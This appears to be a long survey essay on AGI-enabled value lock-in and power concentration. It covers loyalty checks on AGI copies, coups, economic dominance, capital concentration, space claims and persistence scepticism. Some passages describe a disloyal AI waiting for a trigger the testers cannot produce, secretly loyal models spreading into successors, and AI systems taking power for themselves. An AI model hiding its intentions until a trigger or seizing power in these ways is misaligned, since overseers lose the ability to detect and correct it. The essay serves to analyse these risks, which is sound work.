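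Majority voting can correct errors in judgment just as it corrects errors in stored bits. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that a majority does so is about 0.03%. But copies of one AGI may well share blind spots, and if an argument would mislead every copy, voting doesn't reduce the risk of error.

For routine work, the institution could test systems thoroughly and often reset them to a state it trusts. It couldn't so easily reset a system that needed to remember months of research, so other copies that had read much less of the material would have to approve each new idea or design before anyone used it. Supervisors could also put thousands of copies through simulated crises and, with good enough tools, inspect their intentions directly. A disloyal system might still wait for a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors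 of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an unprecedented input like this. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

### Invasion, disaster and the lifetime of the Sun

Foreigners have often changed a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign armies or richer neighbours to put pressure on it. No world government has existed, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence about the future, because until recently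 one wasn't technically possible.

The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. The argument therefore works only if AI societies would be much hardier than human ones, and there is some reason to expect this. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust that kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared, and natural diseases wouldn't affect them.

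The difficulties grow over longer periods. In one to two billion years, changes in the Sun will kill the plants and animals on Earth, so any institution would have to move to other solar systems to outlast them. It might eventually meet aliens there that are at least as powerful as itself, though the models that Finnveden and colleagues trust most suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away.

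They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it without any progress, but they give no percentage. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. They call their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about keeping AI systems aligned, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. These judgements are about whether such a society is possible, so the chance that someone will build one must be lower.

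### Treaties between rivals

Lock-in might not require a world government. MacAskill points out that a single country could use the same methods at home, and its constitution would matter in the long run if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two rival countries could also sign a treaty that AI enforced, and both would gain if it spared them a war. Each would build all its military and police systems to obey the treaty and check that the other had done the same. To check, people would have to work out an AI system's goals from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can do this reliably today, but it seems possible in principle.

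Finnveden and colleagues expect disagreement between powerful groups within a society to be a bigger obstacle to lock-in than cost, but they think AI could help overcome this obstacle too. Groups with different values could design an AI system around a compromise and give it enough power to enforce the deal. No group would then have to fear that another would break the deal later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention third-party "treaty bots", and warn that agreements relying on them could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. Suppose two countries agree never to station troops within fifty miles of the river between them, and the river later shifts a hundred miles east. Both governments would now prefer a different line, but their armies obey the old text. A clause allowing changes by joint consent would prevent this, and would still protect each side against the other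 changing its mind alone, which is mainly what each wanted. But leaders who distrusted their successors might deliberately leave the clause out.

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest legal proposal. A government's AI agents would carry out all its instructions except those that would breach a designated treaty, so the treaty would limit what they did without becoming their goal. Agreements on advanced AI might otherwise require monitoring so close that it exposed rivals' sensitive information, and the proposal is partly meant to ease this problem. It still faces unsolved technical, legal and political problems.

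Enforceable bargains could sometimes help reverse lock-in. The rulers who might have agreed to hold free elections in exchange for a trillion dollars had no way to make a deal that both sides could trust. A treaty bot might make such a deal possible, if the rulers wanted it and agreed to install the bot.

### Long lives, designed successors and edited minds

The methods described so far mostly replace people with AI systems, but MacAskill also considers technologies that would keep the same people in power or ensure that their successors agreed with them. AGI might speed up medical research enough to stop people from ageing, and digital people wouldn't age. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have more reason to entrench their power, because they could enjoy its benefits themselves, even if they didn't care what happened after their deaths.

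If rulers did die, they might be able to choose what their successors wanted. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences that someone has designed, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks most subjects of a future dictatorship are more likely to have been designed to support it than to hate it secretly, as people tend to imagine, in which case the regime wouldn't need secret police.

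Values could become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones start out with better views. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works in the same way. If it does, loving parents could halt it by choosing their children's moral beliefs. Parents in 1750 with that ability might have made sure that their children never doubted slavery, and few people in the next generation would have seen anything to correct.

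People might also edit their own beliefs and desires. One believer who makes his own faith unshakeable would have little effect on society, but social pressure could make the practice common. MacAskill imagines communities that expect their members to make themselves permanently unable to accept racism, communism or whatever else the community condemns. Some of these changes would remove any motive to undo them. For example, someone might make himself want to obey a religious teacher and also want to keep that desire.

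New technology has often upset settled values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity this source of change would disappear, because people would already have made nearly every important invention. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The comparison assumes that societies eventually settle into a stable state, which a sceptic would dispute.

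Finnveden and colleagues suspect that values might stabilise by default if technological maturity came together with very long lives, easy and reliable alignment, and AI systems that were equally capable whatever their goals. A dominant institution with unlimited loyal AI systems might be safe from new inventions even earlier, since hardly any of them would let a powerless group defeat it. But they admit that technology could force some institutions to choose between their aims. An institution that wants to keep power, do what its citizens want and leave their beliefs alone would have to give up one of these aims if a new technology led citizens to want a different government. An institution that only wants to keep power would not face this choice, so a brutal regime may be easier to lock in than a decent one.

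MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Roughly, this means that events this century will settle about a third of the current uncertainty about how well the future will go. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### The objection that learning changes values

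Perhaps the most serious objection is that an AGI can't do its job for long without learning, and that learning may change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues say that people appear to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and that if AGI did the same, new experiences might sometimes shift its values. They proposed resets and consultations with the original mostly with this case in mind. If the AGI's goals instead sat in a separate file that the rest of the system only read from, protecting that file would be enough.

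*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that no real intelligence can keep knowledge apart from values. A system that has to act can't examine every fact and line of reasoning, so it needs values to pick out the ones that matter. If this is right, designers will never have a separate set of goals to protect. Even so, a system could learn some facts without its values changing. A doctor's values affect which symptoms she notices, but she can learn about a new disease without caring any less about her patients.

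AI systems will also help to build their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on other countries. Steering one system is already difficult, and the paper says that steering many generations of successors will probably be harder. A lasting guarantee would probably also require designers to suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many researchers think will be needed to correct accidents. The paper calls a power to fix behaviour indefinitely "ripe for misuse", because it could serve malicious principles as well as good ones. A dominant institution could avoid the problem of successors by never upgrading its AI, but it would then have to prevent everyone else from building anything better.

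Consulting the original AGI also has limits. In the discussion of Forethought's report, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a civilisation whose only fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so an unchanged copy of the original would presumably accept it too. The civilisation would then rebuild itself around something its founders never wanted, even though none of its stored data had been corrupted. The civilisation could instead fix one particular design as its goal, but that design might have been a poor choice from the start.

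Finnveden broadly agrees. A society that keeps thinking about its values can have many people and AI systems check each argument, and he guesses that a competent one would usually get things right in the end. But he can't promise that it would keep its original values. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that societies that think hard about ethics might all reach similar conclusions. If so, a wide range of values could be locked in only if institutions refused to investigate ethics.

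Such an institution could keep its AI systems away from any argument that might change them. When Dai asked how it could recognise those arguments, Finnveden answered that it could be "unreasonably conservative". Most systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy, though he added that this "seems like a bad idea". Dai doubted that the institution could separate technological work from philosophy, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. For example, a regime that could copy minds would have to decide whether a copy inherited its original's property and criminal record.

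Dai also thought the expected loss from lock-in mattered more than its feasibility. If the only method that works would lose 99% of the future's potential value, people who care about the future as a whole have good reason not to use it, but rulers who care mainly about staying in power might not mind.

The most extreme option is to halt technological progress as well. AI systems would then have little to learn and few new cases to judge, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are so confident that values and institutions could be held fixed for millions of years. But a society that halted progress too early might never be able to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. It would also give up most economic growth. If a regime halted progress soon after taking power, later generations would be little richer than its founders, and the argument for leaving costs to richer descendants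 would no longer apply. If it waited until everyone was rich, later generations might have more than enough money for repair, but the regime would have forbidden the thinking that could show them what was wrong.

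## The view that power could settle in few hands

An institution that wanted to keep its values fixed for millions of years would first need power that nobody else could challenge. No group has that much power today. A group might get it by taking over a government, or a country that leads in AI might outgrow all the others. Power could also slowly concentrate among the people who own machines, or go to whoever claims the resources of space first. And people might lose power to AI systems without anybody planning it.

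### Taking over a government with few helpers

Loyal AI soldiers and officials could protect a regime from betrayal, but they could also help someone take power. Today a plotter needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004%. If the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could reduce the number of people needed to a handful or just one, even in an established democracy.

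A president might buy AI systems that obey only him, and use them to replace officers who would refuse an illegal order. An executive at an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to her. If the army later bought that model, or engineers used it to build its successors, her influence could spread to systems she had no part in building. Or the heads of the leading AI project might keep its best systems to themselves, giving them something like a million expert hackers and strategists while everybody else had far fewer. Replacing an army takes robots that can fight, but AI hackers and strategists need only computers, so a group with exclusive access might be able to act sooner.

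In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them. They could hardly use people to keep those systems in check while also cutting people out, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, though people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

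The plotters would have less of an advantage if courts, rival companies and the rest of the army had AI systems about as good as theirs, because those systems could search for hidden loyalties and help organise resistance. A coup is therefore most likely to work while one group has far better AI than the others.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A lead in AI might bring power to a whole country without a coup or a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which offers its conclusions tentatively, starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as big as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as big in a century. But if AGI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output, and growth speeds up as the economy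 gets bigger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so the larger of two economies always grows faster.

Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc produces 69% of the total after ten years, 86% after fifteen, and 98% after sixteen and a half. Taken literally, the equation makes the larger bloc's output infinite two months later, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then.

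The leading country has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks its share could reach about 70% if AI did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and the US and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if the leader's economy were doubling every year, it would recover in under two years, and its government might think economic dominance worth the wait.

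Forethought's main reason for doubt is that countries that are behind can adopt technologies instead of inventing them. Japan and China did this in the twentieth century, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. An AI leader might also spread its technology willingly. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to turn a car plant into a robot plant, and Germany would then have those robots and the robots they built. The US government could ban such sales, but it would have to overrule American companies and make Americans poorer for a time. Forethought can imagine such a ban if a small group had already taken power in a coup, or if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals and extended today's export controls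 on AI chips.

In an online discussion of the essay, a reader replied that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking and human spies would have nowhere to work. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about espionage, but it does less to answer the point about German factories, which concerns things that companies are eager to sell.

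A single company might find it easier than a country to refuse such sales, but it would have to build its own physical economy very fast. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before rivals catch up with its AI. The machinery would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, which Forethought considered more likely just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. A later note on the essay gives the company better odds if its AI software has first improved very rapidly.

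### Owning the machines

Power could also build up through ordinary saving and investment. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can do all the work. They point out that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. When rich people save and buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise, so this kind of inequality has tended to correct itself.

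In a standard model of production,

capital income / labour income = *b* × (*K*/*L*)^((*ε* − 1)/*ε*)

where *K* is the stock of capital, *L* is the number of workers, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the elasticity of substitution, here between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives a third of all income, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If *ε* is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5%. If *ε* is 1, it doesn't change, and if *ε* is 2, it rises to 83%. In practice capital's share has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, because new inventions have let each worker make use of more equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the US.

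They expect advanced AI and robots to push *ε* above 1, in which case nearly all income would eventually go to owners of capital. Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of what poorer people own is housing, and a cheap house near Kansas City, for example, would contribute little to an economy of robot factories.

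If everybody then saved the same share of income and earned the same return, inequality would stop growing at some very high level. But rich people usually save a larger share. They also tend to earn higher returns, partly because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and take money only from large investors. Suppose one family starts with $1 billion, earns 40% a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, so its fortune grows 36% a year. Another starts with $100,000, earns 30% and reinvests four fifths, so its savings grow 24% a year. Neither earns wages. After thirty years the first family has about $10 trillion and the second about $63 million. Both are much richer, but the first is now 160,000 times as rich as the second, up from 10,000 times at the start.

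Suppose a country has 1,000 families of the first kind and 100 million of the second. At the start, the ordinary families own 91% of all wealth. After thirty years they own 38%, and after sixty years they own less than 4%, even though each of them has $40 billion by then.

Today people can catch up by saving from their wages or by starting a company, but in a fully automated economy wages would be a tiny part of all income and AI systems would start the companies. Heirs could still waste a fortune, but trusts can already make that difficult, and AI might make them harder to break. A family that did waste its fortune could probably never earn it back. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up, because they have done so mainly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive.

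Trammell and Patel think governments could prevent this with high, progressive taxes on capital. Redistribution might even get easier in a democracy, because nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work. But investors could move their money faster. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its taxes, so that owners put all their new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour in about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%.

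In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it will approach 100%. He argues that people add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, then each new machine must earn more than 33% a year. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines keep earning that much however many already exist. If returns fell below 33%, people would stop adding capital, perhaps when its share of income was 70% or 80%.

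If workers went on receiving a fifth of all income, the ordinary families in the example could invest part of it every year, and their share would never dwindle to almost nothing. But it is unclear how hard it would be to exceed 33%. Machinery that doubled every year, as Forethought guessed, would do so easily, at least until land, energy or materials ran short. Owners also don't need all of a country's income to control its government.

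Albrecht also objects to the tax. He argues that while labour still matters, taxing capital would mostly hurt workers, because savers would pay for fewer machines and wages would fall. A worldwide tax would stop people from moving capital abroad, but it couldn't stop them from spending money instead of investing it. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but think it would be worthwhile.

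Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is less worried about the inequality itself. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do every job, everyone can have every material thing they want. He also expects people to go on wanting things from other people, including art, podcasts and love. The share of Americans working in farming fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, but the others found jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. These are fair reasons to expect a comfortable life for people without capital, as long as the owners of the machines keep providing for them. They are less reassuring about power, since someone who gets free food and entertainment may still have no say over who controls the police.

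Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI with such abilities still operating under the property law of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes this objection much more strongly. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that several of those premises are unstated, such as that humans will keep owning most of the capital and that somebody will keep enforcing their claims to it. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with nearly all of it. If they couldn't, they would find it very hard to do business, even though they would be doing most of the economy's work. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

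This is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders will own galaxies, but it's little reason to worry less about lock-in. If property rights collapsed, resources would probably go to whoever had the most force, and Mowshowitz expects that to be the AI systems unless a small group of people controls them. He doesn't object to inequality in itself, and says he would happily be a thousand times richer and never age while other people owned galaxies. But he thinks people are often right to fear that great wealth will turn into power.

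### Claiming space first

A country that led the world only because of its technology would lose its lead once there was little left to invent and others had caught up. Forethought points out that it could keep the lead by taking resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country that produced 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy that misses Earth, its rivals could copy all its inventions and still have only a tenth of the energy.

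A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, explains why a small head start might be enough to concentrate power. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun could power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more collectors. The post estimates that after four years a project would have about eighty times its original collecting area. If one country began with $500 million, a rival that started four years later would need to invest $40 billion to catch up. A reader objected that no country with the technology would wait that long, because all of them would be racing to expand. That seems right if rivals know about the project, but the post gives about a 20% chance that someone could pass it off as an ordinary asteroid mine, at least for a while.

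Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy might also be able to stop others from leaving for the stars. If several groups did leave, the long-run result would depend on whether anyone could take a star system from the people who had settled it. Conditions are defence-dominant when territory or resources are much easier to hold than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that the advantage could last indefinitely between star systems.

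The first allocation of star systems would then matter a great deal. If settlers kept whatever they reached first, the groups with the most power at launch could hold nearly everything from then on. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders could end up with nearly everything. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but what they had to offer would depend on the first allocation. All this could happen soon after AI speeds up technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, each carrying an AGI and the robots to build an industry there.

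The case for defence is clearest over very long distances. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) makes this case for a universe that different civilisations have already settled, though its author, the AI researcher Beren Millidge, warns that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through the argument for two technologically mature civilisations in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. A laser that drew on every star in one galaxy could break up a planet in the other in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker would be aiming at where the planet was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet or a star, whose movements are predictable, but hardly ever a habitat that kept changing course at random. A projectile could steer towards its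 target, but even at 90% of the speed of light it would arrive some 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only need to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, and its exhaust would reveal it for thousands of years.

Neighbouring stars are much closer together than galaxies are. A projectile fired at the same speed from four light years away would arrive only about five months after the light from its launch, so the result for galaxies doesn't automatically apply. Defenders would still have all their energy and materials nearby, and they could rebuild with fewer resources than an attacker would need to send new weapons. The forum post's guess is that a defender would need about a fifth of the resources an attacker uses, and possibly as little as a twentieth. Even if that is right, a fivefold advantage protects a settlement only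 from attackers who can send less than five times what it has. Someone who owned a hundred star systems might still take over a neighbour who owned one, unless others helped defend it.

Newly arrived settlers would be especially vulnerable. According to the post, attackers would have the advantage for perhaps twenty years, until the settlers had built a basic swarm of collectors. A swarm around a star is also a fairly easy target. Scattered, wandering habitats would be safer but would use the star's energy less efficiently. Destroying a system would be easier than capturing it, and new physics might provide a weapon that nobody could stop. Strong defences also wouldn't prevent the owners or their descendants from changing their goals.

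If none of these things upset the first allocation, defence-dominance would protect a cruel owner as well as a kind one. Mowshowitz wonders what it would mean to tax a galaxy. Some people therefore want to agree on limits before anyone can make such claims.

### Losing power without a takeover

Coups and land grabs require someone who wants power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if nobody intended it and no AI system rebelled. Governments, companies and cultures have to pay some attention to what people want because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, these institutions have less reason to do so.

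A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue comes from data centres twenty years later, a minister choosing between a hospital and a power station has a financial reason to build the power station, which makes the next budget depend a little more on data centres. This can happen without anyone deciding that citizens should matter less. If the minister chose the hospital, the data centres might move to another country, just as a company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to faster rivals. People who lose income also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to change this by law.

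In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a harsher version, which he calls a tail risk. He argues that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's labour, and that democratic institutions rest partly on this mutual dependence. Once AI and robots can produce wealth and fight wars, elites would have a motive to undo reforms such as public education and no motive to support a universal basic income. He adds that total output might shrink sharply, in part because people who can't compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills. Later generations would then have less wealth to spend on undoing the damage, regardless of who owned it.

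Trammell and Patel don't think democracy has to depend on people being economically useful. People can also have power because they can cause destruction, and AI may make that ability more common, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They hope societies could deliberately preserve a milder form of this power, enough to give everyone a say, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym. Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people could seriously threaten such a state, its rulers would have a strong reason to make the population smaller or easier to control. He also expects AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and human investors would understand them less well.

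Kulveit's side of the argument about viruses seems stronger. But a gradual loss of power should be easier to stop than a coup, because it would take years and people would keep their legal rights for much of that time. AI advisers that served them faithfully could also tell them what was happening. People would still have to act together, and each country or company would gain something by carrying on while the others stopped.

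### Rich people who are outbid

In the earlier example, each ordinary family had $40 billion after sixty years. These families could easily afford any repair priced by the work involved, such as new drains or a clean river. But the price of some repairs depends on what other people can pay. Suppose an early settler took a star system unfairly, the ordinary families want to buy it for everyone's use, and its owner will sell to the highest bidder. At the start of the sixty years, the 100 million ordinary families together could have bid ten times as much as the 1,000 richest families. By the end, those 1,000 families could outbid them by spending about 4% of their wealth.

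More growth wouldn't necessarily help. If everybody's wealth doubled, ordinary families would be outbid by the same ratio as before, and if the richest families' wealth kept growing faster, ordinary families would fall further behind. The country's average would be misleading, because it would be more than $1 trillion per family while 99.999% of families had $40 billion. The people who want repair may also be only a small part of that majority. If one ordinary family in a hundred cared enough to give everything it had, those families would have about 0.04% of the country's wealth to spend. After a coup, the new rulers could take even that.

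## The view that no early settlement lasts

Ordinary families who couldn't outbid the owner of a star system might still get it back if the owner lost control of it. If every early settlement of values and power collapses on its own within a few centuries, leaving the problem to richer descendants risks some bad centuries but no permanent loss. People who expect such collapses point to history, competition between rivals, or the tendency of thoughtful people to correct their mistakes.

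### The argument from history

Persistence scepticism is the view that the effects of any event short of extinction fade over long periods. Someone can hold this view without predicting how a particular regime would end. Many rulers have tried to make their arrangements permanent with armies, secret police and state religions, and these arrangements have eventually changed or collapsed. The founders could usually explain why theirs would be different. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who claims that the next settlement will last for much better evidence than the earlier founders had.

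The usual reply is that past arrangements ended for particular reasons, such as the deaths of rulers, foreign invasion and new inventions, and that AI could remove many of these causes. If so, the historical record can't settle whether AGI would make the next arrangement permanent, because none of the earlier ones had AGI.

A sceptic can answer that this list of causes is probably incomplete. Few people died of Alzheimer's disease when few lived to eighty. Similarly, a regime that had abolished ageing, rebellion and invasion might fall to something nobody has seen yet, because earlier regimes always fell to other causes first. This is a good reason not to expect any regime to last forever, but a weaker reason to expect an early end, since a regime without the most common causes of collapse would presumably last much longer than its predecessors.

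The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, makes a more careful case about very long periods. He supposes that humanity almost eliminates the risk of extinction and fixes good values in place, leaving only a 1% chance per million years that something undoes this. Even then, the arrangement would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell which present actions would help people so far away. To show how easy it is to invent arguments about them, he offers one for starting a nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% per century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks nobody has a good way to check such stories, including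 those in which today's philanthropists save the distant future.

But he does think people can make modest plans for the next thousand years, and a settlement that lasted that long could do most of the damage of a permanent one, even if it eventually faded, as the sceptic expects. If growth doesn't make the loss of self-government less bad and pure time preference is 0.1% a year, losing it for a thousand years is about 63% as bad as losing it forever.

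### What persistence scepticism costs its holders

If misaligned AI systems killed everyone and then built a civilisation that spread through the galaxy, the civilisation that began on Earth would still exist, with different beings in charge. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a consistent persistence sceptic should aim only to maximise the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives. A sceptic with that aim would have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as his top priority in *The Precipice*.

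A sceptic might answer that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one for as long as it lasted. That may be true, but it implies that an event this century could predictably affect how good the distant future is, which persistence sceptics deny. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sees no strong reason to think we can compare AI rule with human rule but can't compare a US-dominated world with a China-dominated one. Human futures might all resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI future, but he replies that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

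This view weakens even the case for preventing extinction. If people died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of space. If both chances are 50%, human extinction has only a one-in-four chance of leaving the region empty. A sceptic who can't predict whether the replacements would be better or worse than us should therefore think that preventing extinction does about a quarter of the long-run good it first seemed to.

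None of this refutes persistence scepticism. Sceptics can oppose an AI takeover because it would kill or disempower people alive today, and most people would find that reason enough. But if they dismiss a coup by generals because its effects will fade, they can't consistently describe a coup by AI systems as a loss for the next billion years.

### Rivals who won't stand still

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason for doubting that anyone's chosen values will last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he complains that the book mixes up two ways values might stop changing. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the second, many actors keep competing until the values that best help their holders survive and spread become the most common, without anybody planning it.

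Hanson doubts that a takeover will happen, because immortality doesn't make anyone dominant or consistent. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing what it does, and old programs tend to stop working. The only route to a takeover in the book that he finds remotely adequate is a single AI system quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that. He expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

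These are good objections to the idea that immortality is enough for lock-in, but the case for lock-in can rest on more than that. Unlike a city, the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could check its staff against stored originals. A president with a loyal robot army might also take over without any one AI system getting far ahead of everyone else. Hanson has a stronger case when he doubts that designers can keep an AI system's values separate from everything it learns, since nobody has yet shown how to do that.

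MacAskill also writes that societies tend to be easy to change early on and rigid later. He compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. In ancient China, many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, but by the Song dynasty the prevailing ideas had become much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar early period, and that AI could end it.

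In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity and that he sometimes describes the modern world as unusually uniform. Schliesser also denies that technology naturally makes values more alike. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also produced a great many new ones. Historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, and Schliesser suspects that ideas stay diverse partly because no empire is strong enough to suppress them. He finds it utopian to assume, as in Finnveden and colleagues' main scenario, that most of the great powers would agree to set up a single institution, especially while climate change strains them.

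The missing measure weakens the comparison with glass. But lock-in doesn't require the present to be unusually fluid, only that several outcomes are still possible and that some event, such as a conquest or an agreement between the great powers, could rule most of them out. Conquest ended the Warring States period in 221 BC, when the state of Qin defeated its last rival. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the kind of state it had created lasted much longer, and the next dynasty soon ruled a unified empire again.

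### An order that nobody chose

Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to regulate competition. He therefore worries about MacAskill's proposals, which include centuries of protected moral reflection and rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. An authority able to enforce these could itself cause lock-in.

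Leaving competition unchecked also has dangers. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but a band that refused to farm for that reason would probably have lost its land.

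Modern societies seem to have more freedom than this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, though Assadi thinks this probably makes them less competitive. Modern societies can make such choices because they are far above subsistence, and because technology changes so fast that no set of practices stays the most competitive for long. If invention slowed down, selection would have time to eliminate less competitive practices, and whatever worked best at the final level of technology might remain dominant indefinitely. So technological maturity might protect a dictator from disruption, but it could also make permanent a social order that nobody designed.

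Competition can also change what people want. If companies could copy and edit digital workers, they would most often copy the workers who concentrated hardest and least wanted a holiday, then edit those copies and choose again. After enough rounds, this process might have shaped nearly everyone. If competition then stopped, the people deciding what to do next would already have the values it had favoured.

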